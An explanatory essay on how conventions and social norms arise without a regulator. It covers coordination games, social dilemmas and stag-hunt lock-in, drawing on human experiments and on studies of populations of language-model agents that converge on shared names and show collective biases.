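# Can decentralised systems coordinate without regulation? Conventions, emergent norms and the race-to-the-bottom objection

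## What does it mean to coordinate without a regulator?

Many independent parties coordinate without regulation when they settle on compatible ways of acting although nobody has the power to impose them. Prisoners of war did this when they came to use cigarettes as money. Fishing crews try to do it when each limits its catch so that the stock can recover. Such groups are decentralised systems, in which the parties (people, firms, states, computer programs) each choose for themselves and none can set and enforce rules for all. A regulator is a party outside the interaction that sets rules for everyone in it and can penalise those who break them, as a fisheries ministry does with quotas and fines.

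Optimists about decentralised systems can cite David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) credits him with a detailed model of how social order can arise from individual decisions, without an explicit agreement or a central authority to supervise it. Pessimists argue that a firm that pays for clean production may lose customers to a competitor that does not. Each firm then has a reason to keep cutting its standards, and the result is a race to the bottom. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they tend to have different problems in mind.

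### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes such problems with tables of payoffs. Take a matching game first. Two players each name a letter, and neither can see the other's choice in advance. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; if they differ, both lose 50. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, set these payoffs for groups of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, the table looks like this, with Player 1's payoff on the left in each cell:

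| | Player 2 names Q | Player 2 names M |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 names Q | 100, 100 | −50, −50 |
| Player 1 names M | −50, −50 | 100, 100 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. To find one, go through the cells and ask whether either player would want to move. When both name Q, a player who switched to M would fall from 100 to −50, so both stay put, and the same goes for M and M. Where the letters differ, either player could gain 150 by switching, so neither of those cells is an equilibrium. (There is also an equilibrium in which both players toss a coin. It pays 25 points on average, and the slightest lean towards one letter upsets it.)

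The players have two good answers and no way to tell which one the other has in mind. Let p be Player 1's estimate of the probability that Player 2 will name Q. Naming Q then earns 100p − 50(1 − p) points on average, and naming M earns 100(1 − p) − 50p. Q is the better choice whenever p is above one half, so p is all Player 1 needs to know about Player 2. In the ten-letter version that Ashery and colleagues mostly used, two players guessing blindly would match one time in ten and each lose 35 points a round on average, while two players who both expect Q would gain 100 each. The incentive to match does not depend on goodwill. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points, and the instructions did not mention that it belonged to a population.

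The prisoner's dilemma has a different structure. Its name comes from a story about two prisoners under separate interrogation, each of whom can keep silent or confess. The economist Robert Sugden has a homelier version, in which two academics swap houses for a sabbatical and each must decide whether to look after the other's place or leave it in a mess, which is easier. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests of cooperation among AI agents, give the game these payoffs:

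| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player starts with 1 point. A player who cooperates gives up 1 point, and the other player gains 2. Against a cooperator, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting yields exactly 1 more whatever p is, so it strictly dominates cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it leaves both players with 1 when they could have had 2.

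So players' expectations of each other determine what they should choose in the matching game, but make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. If the players in the matching game can telephone each other beforehand and Player 1 says "Q", Player 2 has no reason to doubt it and good reason to choose Q too. If the two academics ring each other and promise to clean, each can still avoid the work by breaking the promise. They need a reason to cooperate that isn't in the table, such as conscience, reputation, the prospect of another swap next summer, or a fine.

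The matching game is a coordination game, which has several equilibria and in which each party mainly wants to match what the others do. Their interests need not coincide perfectly. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), describes two people who want to spend the day together, although one would rather play golf and the other would rather go to the opera. Each would still rather join the other's activity than do their own alone. The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated.

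*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) takes an example of a social dilemma in finance from work by the economist Eric Budish and colleagues. Trading firms pay to react milliseconds faster than their rivals, because the fastest firm captures the profit from momentary price gaps. A dedicated cable cut the round-trip time for signals between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, then microwave links cut it to 8.5 and made the cable obsolete. This spending raises the speed a firm needs to profit from the price gaps but does not close them. A firm that chose not to invest in speed would lose out to the first rival that did, and no firm can penalise another for being fast.

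### Conventions and social norms

In a coordination game, the parties can get by with a convention: a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, where another regularity would have served as well. Hume's illustration is two men in a rowing boat. To move at all they must pull in time, and they fall into a rhythm without promising each other anything. The American philosopher David Lewis turned the idea into an exact definition in 1969. For Lewis, a regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when:

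1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. there is an alternative regularity, incompatible with the existing one, that everyone would prefer all to follow on the same proviso.

All five must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Lewis later relaxed "everyone" to "almost everyone".

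The fourth clause requires more than a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver has a reason to change sides. Each driver must also want every other driver to keep to the same side. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test because each defector would prefer the other to cooperate. The fifth clause captures the arbitrariness of conventions, but the philosopher Tyler Burge thinks Lewis's version requires too much self-knowledge. Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe, as a point of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. He argues that they still speak it by convention. That seems right, and the theory needs only a small change to allow for it. An alternative has to be available, but people need not have thought of it.

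A convention is self-enforcing, meaning that the interests and expectations of the people who follow it keep it going without an outside enforcer. How a convention forms is a separate question. However it forms, it can't help the academics with the dirty kitchens, because their interests conflict with the rule, but a social norm could.

For Bicchieri, a social norm exists when enough people know that a rule exists and applies to their situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others expect them to follow it and perhaps will penalise them if they don't (a normative expectation). Because this preference is conditional, a social norm differs from a personal moral rule. A social norm can also exist while nobody is seen to obey it, whereas a convention exists only when it is in use. Bicchieri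 cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and claim a favour in return. They were avoiding a norm of reciprocity, which suggests that the norm still existed.

Bicchieri's most important claim for the present subject is that a social norm changes the game. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation and expects others to comply ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting on a cooperator third, and being the lone cooperator last. Changing one payoff in the table above illustrates this. A lone defector now gets 0.5 instead of 3, because letting down a person whose expectation one accepts as fair takes most of the pleasure out of the gain. Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 2 and defecting 0.5. Against a defector, defecting still yields more, 1 compared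 with 0. Mutual cooperation is now a second equilibrium, so the norm has turned a social dilemma into a coordination game. Expectations matter again, because with these numbers cooperating is the better choice only when p is above 0.4.

It has done so only for those who hold the norm and trust others to keep it. A norm follower who meets defectors will lower p and go back to defecting. Bicchieri finds this pattern in experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, where cooperation began high and fell steeply once some players defected. Her claim describes what a norm does when people have the right preferences and beliefs. It doesn't explain why anyone would come to have them, or would punish those who don't when punishing leaves the punisher worse off.

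The political theorist Gerry Mackie tried to apply the distinction between conventions and social norms to actual practices, and to teach it to students and practitioners, but gave it up as untenable. People also approve or disapprove of how others follow conventions, so the social pressure that was supposed to distinguish norms applies to both. Bicchieri partly agrees. She calls the boundaries "quite blurred in real life" and provides some of the best evidence for this. Table manners began as custom and became a way for aristocrats to exclude everyone else. Driving on the agreed side of the road is the textbook convention, yet people blame reckless drivers as well as getting out of their way.

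The objection succeeds as a warning against sorting practices into two categories, but it does much less to undermine the distinction between the two games. Mackie's own proposal, which revives an older scheme by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, separates social norms of coordination from social norms of cooperation, which is nearly the same distinction under new labels. It is safer to classify the problem than the practice, based on what a party would gain or lose by breaking the rule while everyone else kept it. That party would lose 150 points in the matching game and gain 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma.

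### Three meanings of "without regulation"

The phrase "without regulation" is also ambiguous. It can mean without any rules, without written rules, or without an outside enforcer, and an argument that establishes one of these may give no support to another.

The bare prisoner's dilemma describes a situation with no rules, and the traders' race for speed comes close to it. Financial markets have plenty of rules, but in Budish and colleagues' model of the race, none of them requires a firm to limit its speed. If "without regulation" meant only the absence of rules, the question would already be settled for a single encounter between self-interested players, because the payoffs determine the outcome.

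Having no written rules is a much weaker condition. Social norms in Bicchieri's sense are informal by definition. Nobody codifies "do not stare at someone you pass by", and any sanctions range from gossip to ostracism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports that some legal scholars have recommended such norms as cheap substitutes for law. It also observes that a norm can serve a group's members at the expense of outsiders, as loyalty does in the Mafia. Writing a rule down does not by itself make people follow it. Bicchieri describes a culture in which the law forbids bribing officials and many people privately condemn it, yet bribery is widespread.

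A group without an outside enforcer can still make and enforce many rules. Farmers on one irrigation channel might agree on a rota, write it down, take turns watching the sluices and fine a neighbour who draws water out of turn. Some communities have managed fisheries and irrigation works in roughly this way. Such groups lack regulation only in the sense that no party outside the group makes the rules or imposes the fines. If the farmers hire a guard whom they can dismiss, they still control the enforcement. Whether a party counts as outside also depends on the interaction. A government is a regulator to the firms on its territory, but it is one of the players when it competes with other governments for investment.

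A regulator can make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, whereas under the norm each player still had to believe that the other would probably comply. If a regulator fines every defector 1.5 in the original prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator pays 1.5, less than the 2 for cooperating, and defecting on a defector pays −0.5, less than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperation is then better for any value of p, just as defection was without the fine. This depends on catching defectors, however. If the regulator detects only one defection in three, the fine has to exceed 3 to have the same effect. In the matching game the regulator hardly needs a fine, since it could just announce "Q".

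In coordination games, the question is whether the parties can form a shared expectation, preferably a good one, without a regulator to announce it. In social dilemmas, the question is whether they can keep giving one another a reason not to defect, even when the group is large, its members are strangers and each is competing with the rest.

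## How does a convention arise when nobody sets it?

A player in the matching game who cannot talk to the other needs some reason to expect Q rather than M. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling looked for such reasons by giving people coordination problems to solve. In his best-known problem, two people have agreed to meet in New York tomorrow but have not set a time or place. The standard answer, as Binmore (2008) recounts in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, was Grand Central Station at noon. The payoffs don't favour noon over ten past eleven, but noon is salient, meaning that it stands out, and each person can guess that it stands out for the other. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

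Salience depends only on a shared sense of what is striking, so it needs no history. Language models have something like this shared sense. When Ashery and colleagues let their agents pick from the whole alphabet, every population settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first move. The main experiment excluded A.

Where no option stands out, players can coordinate by precedent. If two players both happen to choose Q, each has a reason to try Q again and can see that the other does too. Pairs of people build elaborate conventions this way. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) had pairs play a colour-matching game first devised for baboons, and the pairs developed arbitrary rankings of the colours that determined which one to choose. Telling players more about the task, or letting them see their partner's screen, delayed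 the convention. When an experienced player joined a novice, the new pair formed a convention faster, but its ranking differed from the one the experienced player had used before.

### Learning from past partners

A precedent between two people doesn't help either of them with a stranger. In a population where partners keep changing, a player can treat past partners as a sample of future ones. Suppose a share x of possible partners name Q and the rest name M. Then x replaces p, the estimated chance that a single partner will name Q, and a player should name Q when they expect more than half of partners to name it. Q's average lead over M is 300x − 150 points a round, which is 30 points when 60% of partners name Q and 120 points when 90% do. A player who holds out for M therefore gives up more points as others switch to Q.

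If 13 of 24 players name Q and 11 name M, each M player has 23 possible partners, 13 of whom name Q, and would gain about 20 points a round by switching. After one switches, the next would gain about 33. A 12–12 split doesn't last either, because each player has 11 partners who agree and 12 who don't, and the first to switch breaks the tie. With ten letters instead of two, naming a letter earns 150 times its share of partners minus 50, so the best choice is the most common letter, even if it is far short of a majority.

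Players can't see what share of the population names each letter, but a small sample is enough for a convention to form. Suppose each player remembers five random partners and names whichever letter most of them named. If 60% of a large population name Q, 68% of players will remember a Q majority and name Q next. With fresh partners each time, that share rises to 81%, then 95%, then more than 99%. A modest lead that arose by accident becomes near-unanimity in four steps, although no player tried to bring that about.

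### The naming game

The naming game is the standard model of this process. Each agent keeps a list of words for the same object, and all the lists start empty.

1. Draw two agents at random, one as speaker and the other as hearer.
2. The speaker picks a word at random from its own list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer's list contains that word, both agents delete every other word they have.
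4. If it doesn't, the hearer adds the word to its list.
5. Go back to step 1.

Here is a short run with four agents. The last four columns show each agent's list after the meeting.

| Meeting | Speaker and hearer | Word | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | dax (new) | dax | dax | empty | empty |
| 2 | C to D | wug (new) | dax | dax | wug | wug |
| 3 | A to C | dax | dax | dax | wug, dax | wug |
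| 4 | C to D | dax | dax | dax | wug, dax | wug, dax |
| 5 | D to B | dax | dax | dax | wug, dax | dax |
| 6 | A to C | dax | dax | dax | dax | dax |

In the fourth meeting, C was just as likely to say "wug", which D already knew. Both would then have cut their lists to "wug", and the group would again have been split two against two. After the sixth meeting, no other word can enter, because agents invent words only when their lists are empty. Larger populations also go through a burst of invention, a long stretch in which words spread and lists change, and a quick collapse to a single word. If the agents have no built-in preference, every word has the same chance of becoming the convention.

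### Software agents and people

In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) wanted a rule that a designer could give to machines before anyone knew what they would have to agree on. They imagined factory robots that must all use the same one of two attachment widgets, both invented after the robots were built. A rule for such robots cannot mention a particular widget or tell them to copy a particular robot. In their game, agents meet one random pair at a time, and each gains 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. Under their rule, "highest cumulative reward", an agent adds up what each option has earned it over a stretch of its past and switches only if the other option's total is higher. In this game, that amounts to choosing the option it has seen other agents use most often.

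Given enough meetings, the agents will provably agree with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, and they will never leave the convention once they reach it. Another proof shows that, for n agents, no rule that relies only on an agent's own experience can guarantee a convention in fewer than roughly n log n meetings. An agent that starts with the wrong option can't change until it is randomly drawn for a meeting, and it takes about that many meetings to draw every agent at least once.

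Shoham and Tennenholtz ran 4,000 simulated trials with 100 agents, each trial consisting of 800 meetings, or 16 per agent on average. In 3,010 of the trials, more than 85% of the agents chose the same option. When agents wiped their memory each time they changed option, the figure rose to 3,298. Forgetting helps because old observations describe a population that has since changed. With a memory of the right length, the agents agreed almost as fast as is theoretically possible.

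The theorem also covers a prisoner's dilemma in which two defectors lose 2 points each. Defectors who keep meeting one another pile up losses until cooperating looks better. The rule solves the matching game quickly, but here it took so long that Shoham and Tennenholtz judged it useless for most applications. It also works only because mutual defection is a loss. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where two defectors still earn 1 each, a population of defectors following this rule would never change.

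People, like these programs, can form a convention that nobody sets. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) describes an online game in which 24 people named a picture of a face. In each round, the software paired players at random with one of their neighbours in a network. The two players proposed any name they chose at the same time, and both earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's, did not know how many others were playing, and earned nothing extra for agreement across the group.

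The experiment compared three networks. In a ring where each player had four near neighbours, pairs in some trials were matching half the time by round 4. Progress then slowed because neighbouring groups had settled on different names. The average match rate was still below 75% after 25 rounds, and no more than 45% of players ever used the same name. Networks where each player had four random neighbours did no better. Where anyone could meet anyone, players matched less often at first, because they rarely met the same partner twice and no local groups could form. But in every such trial, more than 60% of players were using the same name by round 12, and all of them were using it between rounds 20 and 22. Freely mixing groups of 48 also agreed on one name every time.

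The rival camps might have merged if the game had gone on longer. The experimenters set up the game by fixing the payments and the pairings, but nobody chose the name or needed to. Baronchelli reports in *The Naming Game model (some pointers)* that the simple model reproduces the experiment's results, which suggests that people need no more foresight than the agents in the table above.

### Conventions among language models

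Ashery and colleagues put four large language models from 2023 and 2024 in the same position: Meta's Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two random agents each picked from the same ten letters, listed in a new random order every time. Each agent's prompt gave the payoffs and, for the agent's last five rounds, both players' choices and the agent's score. The prompt described a two-player game and did not indicate that the partner kept changing.

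All four models reached a convention. Three did so by about round 15, and Llama-2, the least advanced, took longer. The average success rate followed the curve that the naming game predicts. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds, and so did populations choosing among 26 options.

If the letters were interchangeable, as in the naming game, each should have won about equally often over many runs. Instead, each model's populations favoured certain letters, and the favourites differed between models. Part of this bias came from individual agents, since those running either Llama-3 model favoured certain letters on their first move. Individual Llama-2 and Claude agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters, but their populations still favoured some.

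To find out why, the researchers limited the choice to Q and M and tracked Llama-3.1's first few moves. With an empty memory, it chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 tries, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After one round, it almost always repeated a letter that had matched (99.4%) and switched from one that had not (97.3%). The two letters were still level overall. On the third move, M's share rose to 56.3% because the model responded differently to two failures depending on their order. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. As more agents chose M, it succeeded more often, and the population moved towards it.

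Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that arises without individual bias. That is true of the first move, but a single agent's responses on the third move are already lopsided. Someone could find the bias without running a population by testing one copy of the model with invented histories, but a test of first choices alone will miss it.

The last experiment tested how firmly a convention holds. The researchers started with a population in full agreement, with only the agreed letter in every agent's memory, and added "committed" agents that always named the other letter. Once there were enough of these, everyone else switched. In similar experiments with people, about a quarter of the group was enough. Here, the number needed depended on the model and the letter. In a population of 48 Llama-3 agents, one committed agent (about 2%) could overturn agreement on the weaker letter.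 Overturning agreement on the stronger letter among Llama-2 agents took 67%. Llama-3.1 populations that began in agreement on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. The way the agents chose did not sustain that agreement, even though it was an equilibrium according to the payoffs.

### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything spontaneous happened. They point out that the simulation code contains the naming game's deletion rule, under which two agents that match on a word delete all their other words. This rule by itself makes further matches on that word more likely.

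Barrie and Törnberg's larger worry is that language models were probably trained on the research on coordination games and may be reproducing its findings. They gave 14 models a description of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on one option.

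Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend their experiment on both points. They call the deletion rule a standard part of the naming game, and argue that it explains how a pair agrees but not how the whole population does. Different pairs agree on different letters, and if they all stuck to their first success the population would stay divided. The rule also treats all letters alike, so it can't explain why the population settles on some more often than others.

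They argue that the research literature in the training data cannot tell an agent whether to say Q or M. When they asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, every model said one opponent in all five attempts. An agent that doesn't know it is in a population can hardly be following a remembered plan for bringing a population to agreement. Agents following a script also wouldn't give in to a committed minority, or drop an established letter unprompted as Llama-3.1 did. They accept that contamination can ruin other experiments. In informal tests with the ultimatum game, a well-known bargaining game, most models said they were basing their choices on published studies.

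The dispute over the deletion rule is the easier one to settle, because someone could run the simulation without the rule. The reply doesn't include such a run, but there is indirect evidence. In the close-up test of Llama-3.1's first moves, the model repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time when it had only a short history to go on. The models already seem to do most of what the rule would make them do.

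Barrie and Törnberg's interviews show that models can recognise the game when asked, but not that this knowledge guides their play. The reply also proves less than it may seem to about where the models got their habits. Agents that had learned from textbooks to repeat a success and copy their partner after a failure would still converge, and would still eventually yield to partners who never change their choice. So neither the convergence nor the committed-minority results can rule out a borrowed rule of thumb. The models' preference for certain letters is harder for Barrie and Törnberg to account for, since no textbook recommends M over Q, although quirks of the training data could still explain it.

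Whether a group needs a regulator depends little on where the rule of thumb came from. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention research in which economics students reached equilibrium in coordination games more often than other people, presumably because they had studied such games. Those students still had to agree on one equilibrium without anyone picking it for them, and so did the models. The dispute matters more for predicting how models would behave in a situation that nobody has written about.

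### Does a convention need common knowledge?

Lewis's definition requires a convention to be common knowledge among those who follow it. The players who named the face did not know how many others there were, and the language models assumed they were playing a single partner. Neither group could have had common knowledge of what the whole population was doing, so by his definition neither had a convention, even when every member was using the same name.

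Binmore concludes that Lewis's definition is at fault. In the formal theory of knowledge, a fact becomes common knowledge only through a public event, which is one that cannot happen without everybody knowing that it has. Eye contact between two people is such an event, but millions of drivers have never watched one another learn which side of the road to use. Lewis's weaker version, which allows some exceptions, has the same problem because it still requires common knowledge that most drivers conform.

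A serious argument on Lewis's side involves two generals on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together, but either will suffer badly if he attacks alone. One sends a messenger to propose an attack, and the enemy may catch him. If the messenger gets through, the other general sends back a confirmation but cannot know whether it arrived. If the first general then confirms that he received it, he has the same doubt about his own message. However many messengers get through, the plan never becomes common knowledge.

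The economist Ariel Rubinstein turned the story into a game between two players whose computers confirm every message automatically. He proved that if the players stick to the default action when no message is sent, the only equilibrium is to stick to it however many confirmations arrive. A player still waiting for a reply can't tell whether the last message was lost or the reply to it was. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, in which case the partner has seen one message fewer. If a partner in that position would stick to the default, the player should too, and the same reasoning applies after each further message.

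Yet friends arrange to meet for coffee with one text and one "OK". Binmore traces the paradox to the automatic replies. When he and Larry Samuelson let the players decide whether to confirm, they found that, for any number of messages fixed in advance, there is an equilibrium with full cooperation. One proposal and one reply are enough, but a long string of confirmations also works. Binmore compares the latter to dinner guests who inch towards the door while exchanging assurances that it is all right to leave.

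He also describes a bargaining experiment that he and colleagues ran at the University of Michigan. Two players each demanded a sum of money, and both got what they asked for if the demands were compatible and nothing if they weren't. Subjects first played ten rounds against robots that steered their group towards one of four ways of dividing the money, then thirty rounds against random members of that group. Every group ended at an equilibrium, but different groups ended at different ones. Subjects learned their group's division by playing a series of partners, without any public announcement, and afterwards tended to describe it as the fair one.

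Binmore's account of how conventions arise and persist is more convincing than Lewis's. Lewis's definition excludes most of the conventions people live by, which makes it a poor guide to what decentralised groups can do. A defender could reply that Lewis was addressing a different question, namely what fully rational people would need in order to justify conforming. Common knowledge matters more when everyone has to change at the same moment. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in the early hours of 3 September 1967, and drivers could not have managed that by learning from one oncoming car at a time.

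## Can a group get stuck with a bad convention?

Swedish drivers kept left because other drivers did, and they would have had the same reason to keep left even if the rule had been a nuisance to them all. A convention can therefore last when everyone would be better off under a different one.

The standard example is the stag hunt, named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters each decide, without consulting the other, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone.

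| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two equilibria in which each hunter makes a definite choice. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, a hunter who tries for a stag drops from 3 to 0. Both prefer hunting stag together. Unlike a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, neither can gain by letting down a partner who is hunting stag. Two hare hunters keep hunting hare only because each expects the other to.

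Let p be the probability that the other hunter goes for the stag. Hunting stag then yields 4p on average, and hunting hare always yields 3, so stag is worth choosing only if p is at least 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets p at one half, expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. In a symmetric game with two options, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its action is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either. Hunting hare is therefore risk dominant, although both hunters do better if they hunt stag together. In the matching game with Q and M, the threshold is one half, so neither letter is risk dominant.

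### What mistakes do in the long run

In a population that learns from past partners, hunters turn to stag when more than three-quarters of the others hunt it, and to hare when fewer do. If nobody ever made a mistake, the first convention to form would last for good. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models players who know only part of what others have done, usually choose the best reply to it, and occasionally make a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically plays one equilibrium almost all the time over the long run, wherever it started, and Young calls this equilibrium stochastically stable. In a companion result, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) finds that the equilibrium that lasts in games like the stag hunt is the risk-dominant one. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) points out that this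 equilibrium may leave everyone worse off than they could be.

Suppose each of 22 hunters chooses stag or hare, whichever would have been the better choice given how many hunted each last season. One time in ten, a hunter goes after the other animal by mistake. A stag convention breaks down when at least 6 hunters make this mistake in the same season, which happens about once in 55 seasons. A hare convention breaks down only when at least 17 do, which happens about once in six trillion seasons. The group will therefore spend nearly all its time hunting hare.

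This calculation treats all mistakes as equally likely. Young also describes a version in which people make mistakes less often when those mistakes would reduce their payoff more. That makes hare even safer, since deviating alone lowers a person's payoff by 3 under the hare convention and by only 1 under the stag convention.

However, the long run can be very long. If the hunters err one time in a hundred, even the stag convention lasts about 15 million seasons on average. The theory identifies the more durable convention, but a group's starting point may matter more over any period the group is likely to care about. Retirement age in the United States is a milder example of a habit outlasting its reason. Social security originally encouraged people to retire at 65. Young recounts that a legal change in the early 1960s made expected benefits about the same for anyone retiring between 62 and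 65, yet retirements still peaked at 65 well into the 1990s.

### Larger groups, more certain outcomes

Ashery and colleagues had found that populations of language models can favour a letter that their members do not favour individually. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) investigated how this depends on group size. Every agent in a population ran the same model, which was GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B. An agent that remembers up to five rounds of a two-word game can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose either word given each memory, and used those probabilities to run large simulations.

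The agents chose between socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman", with equal rewards for either choice. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had and sometimes created one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

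Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of 3 settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for groups of 10, 98.1% for groups of 100 and 100% for groups of 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide which word wins in a small group, but in a large group they average out, and the outcome depends on how agents respond to their memories. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two of the eleven word pairs, large Llama populations never agreed.

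Both words had the same payoff, so these populations, unlike hare hunters, were not stuck with a worse one. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and collective preferences, not a conflict with human values. But a group that reliably adopts the word its members initially disfavoured does not tend to find the convention they would have picked. Testing one agent before any interaction would not reveal this.

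### Who meets whom, and what they remember

In those simulations, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the same recorded behaviour to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Giving each agent only four fixed neighbours slowed agreement by a factor of up to twelve, although some Llama populations agreed faster. The network changed the winning word in only two of 42 combinations of model and word pair. In one of these, GPT-4o populations of 100,000 always settled on "she" rather than "he" when everyone could meet, but always on "he" when each agent had four neighbours.

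Sparse contact can also leave a group divided. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 games among 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each connected to three others. The agents' choices fitted the rule "do what is best against your partners' recent choices", which is close to what Young assumes. Agents in tight clusters mostly matched their neighbours, but different clusters kept different letters. Longer memories left more rival letters in use on every kind of network. In the less clustered networks, the final rate of matching fell from 99.6% when agents remembered two meetings to 85.2% when they remembered ten, because old experience kept them choosing letters that others had dropped. Agents that linked separate clusters did worst, since their neighbours disagreed.

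Some memory is necessary, though. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, found that none of the 45 runs in which agents had no record of past partners ended in agreement. All 90 runs with a record of three or ten meetings reached agreement at least briefly, but it did not always last. Populations of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model, were still in agreement at the end of only 6 of their 18 runs.

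They also tried pairing agents with whoever had the most similar preferences. In a mixed population of ten, every agent met someone in every round, yet none of the 27 runs reached agreement. More contact between camps usually helped, but some combinations of models stayed divided even then. In one population, agents running the model Yi adopted the other camp's word in at most 3% of the encounters where they could have, although Yi agents had no such trouble agreeing among themselves.

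A network can also affect who benefits from a convention. Young reviews an experiment by Edoardo Gallo in which six buyers bargained over 17 tokens with a computerised seller, and learned about the seller's past demands through their contacts. When every buyer had four contacts, buyers demanded about 10% more than they did in a star network, where five of the six heard only from the buyer in the middle. Someone who hears few reports is easily frightened by a couple of tough demands. Each side may then be responding as well as it can to the other, even though one side would prefer different terms.

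### Changing a convention from within

A minority that refuses to conform can sometimes change a convention for everyone. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people into ten online groups to play the face-naming game. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who always proposed a different one. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five, they made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the other players adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

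A player gains by switching only if more than half of their partners use the new name, but a committed quarter of the group is enough to change the convention because players rely on small samples. Under the rule from the previous section, players remember five partners and copy the majority. If 25% of a large population always uses the new name, about 10% of the others will happen to remember a majority for it and switch. That raises the share everyone meets next, and the converts grow to 20%, 32%, 48%, 70% and then 92% of the others. If the committed group is only 15%, the process stalls with about 6% of the others converted.

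Longer memories make such accidents rarer and raise the threshold. Centola and colleagues calculate a threshold of 24.3% for large populations, using the memory length that best fitted their subjects, about twelve interactions. They warn that 25% is not a universal figure, and expect the threshold to be somewhat higher where people are attached to the old convention.

The two names in the experiment were equally good, which made switching between them easier than switching from hare to stag. Hunters who remember five partners should switch to stag only if at least four of those partners hunted it. By the same arithmetic, a committed minority would need to be about 40% of the population to move everyone from hare to stag, but only about 3% to move everyone back. The committed stag hunters would also go hungry until the others switched. Young notes that the people best placed to start a change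 often have the most to lose if it fails, which helps explain why duelling lasted so long among the upper classes.

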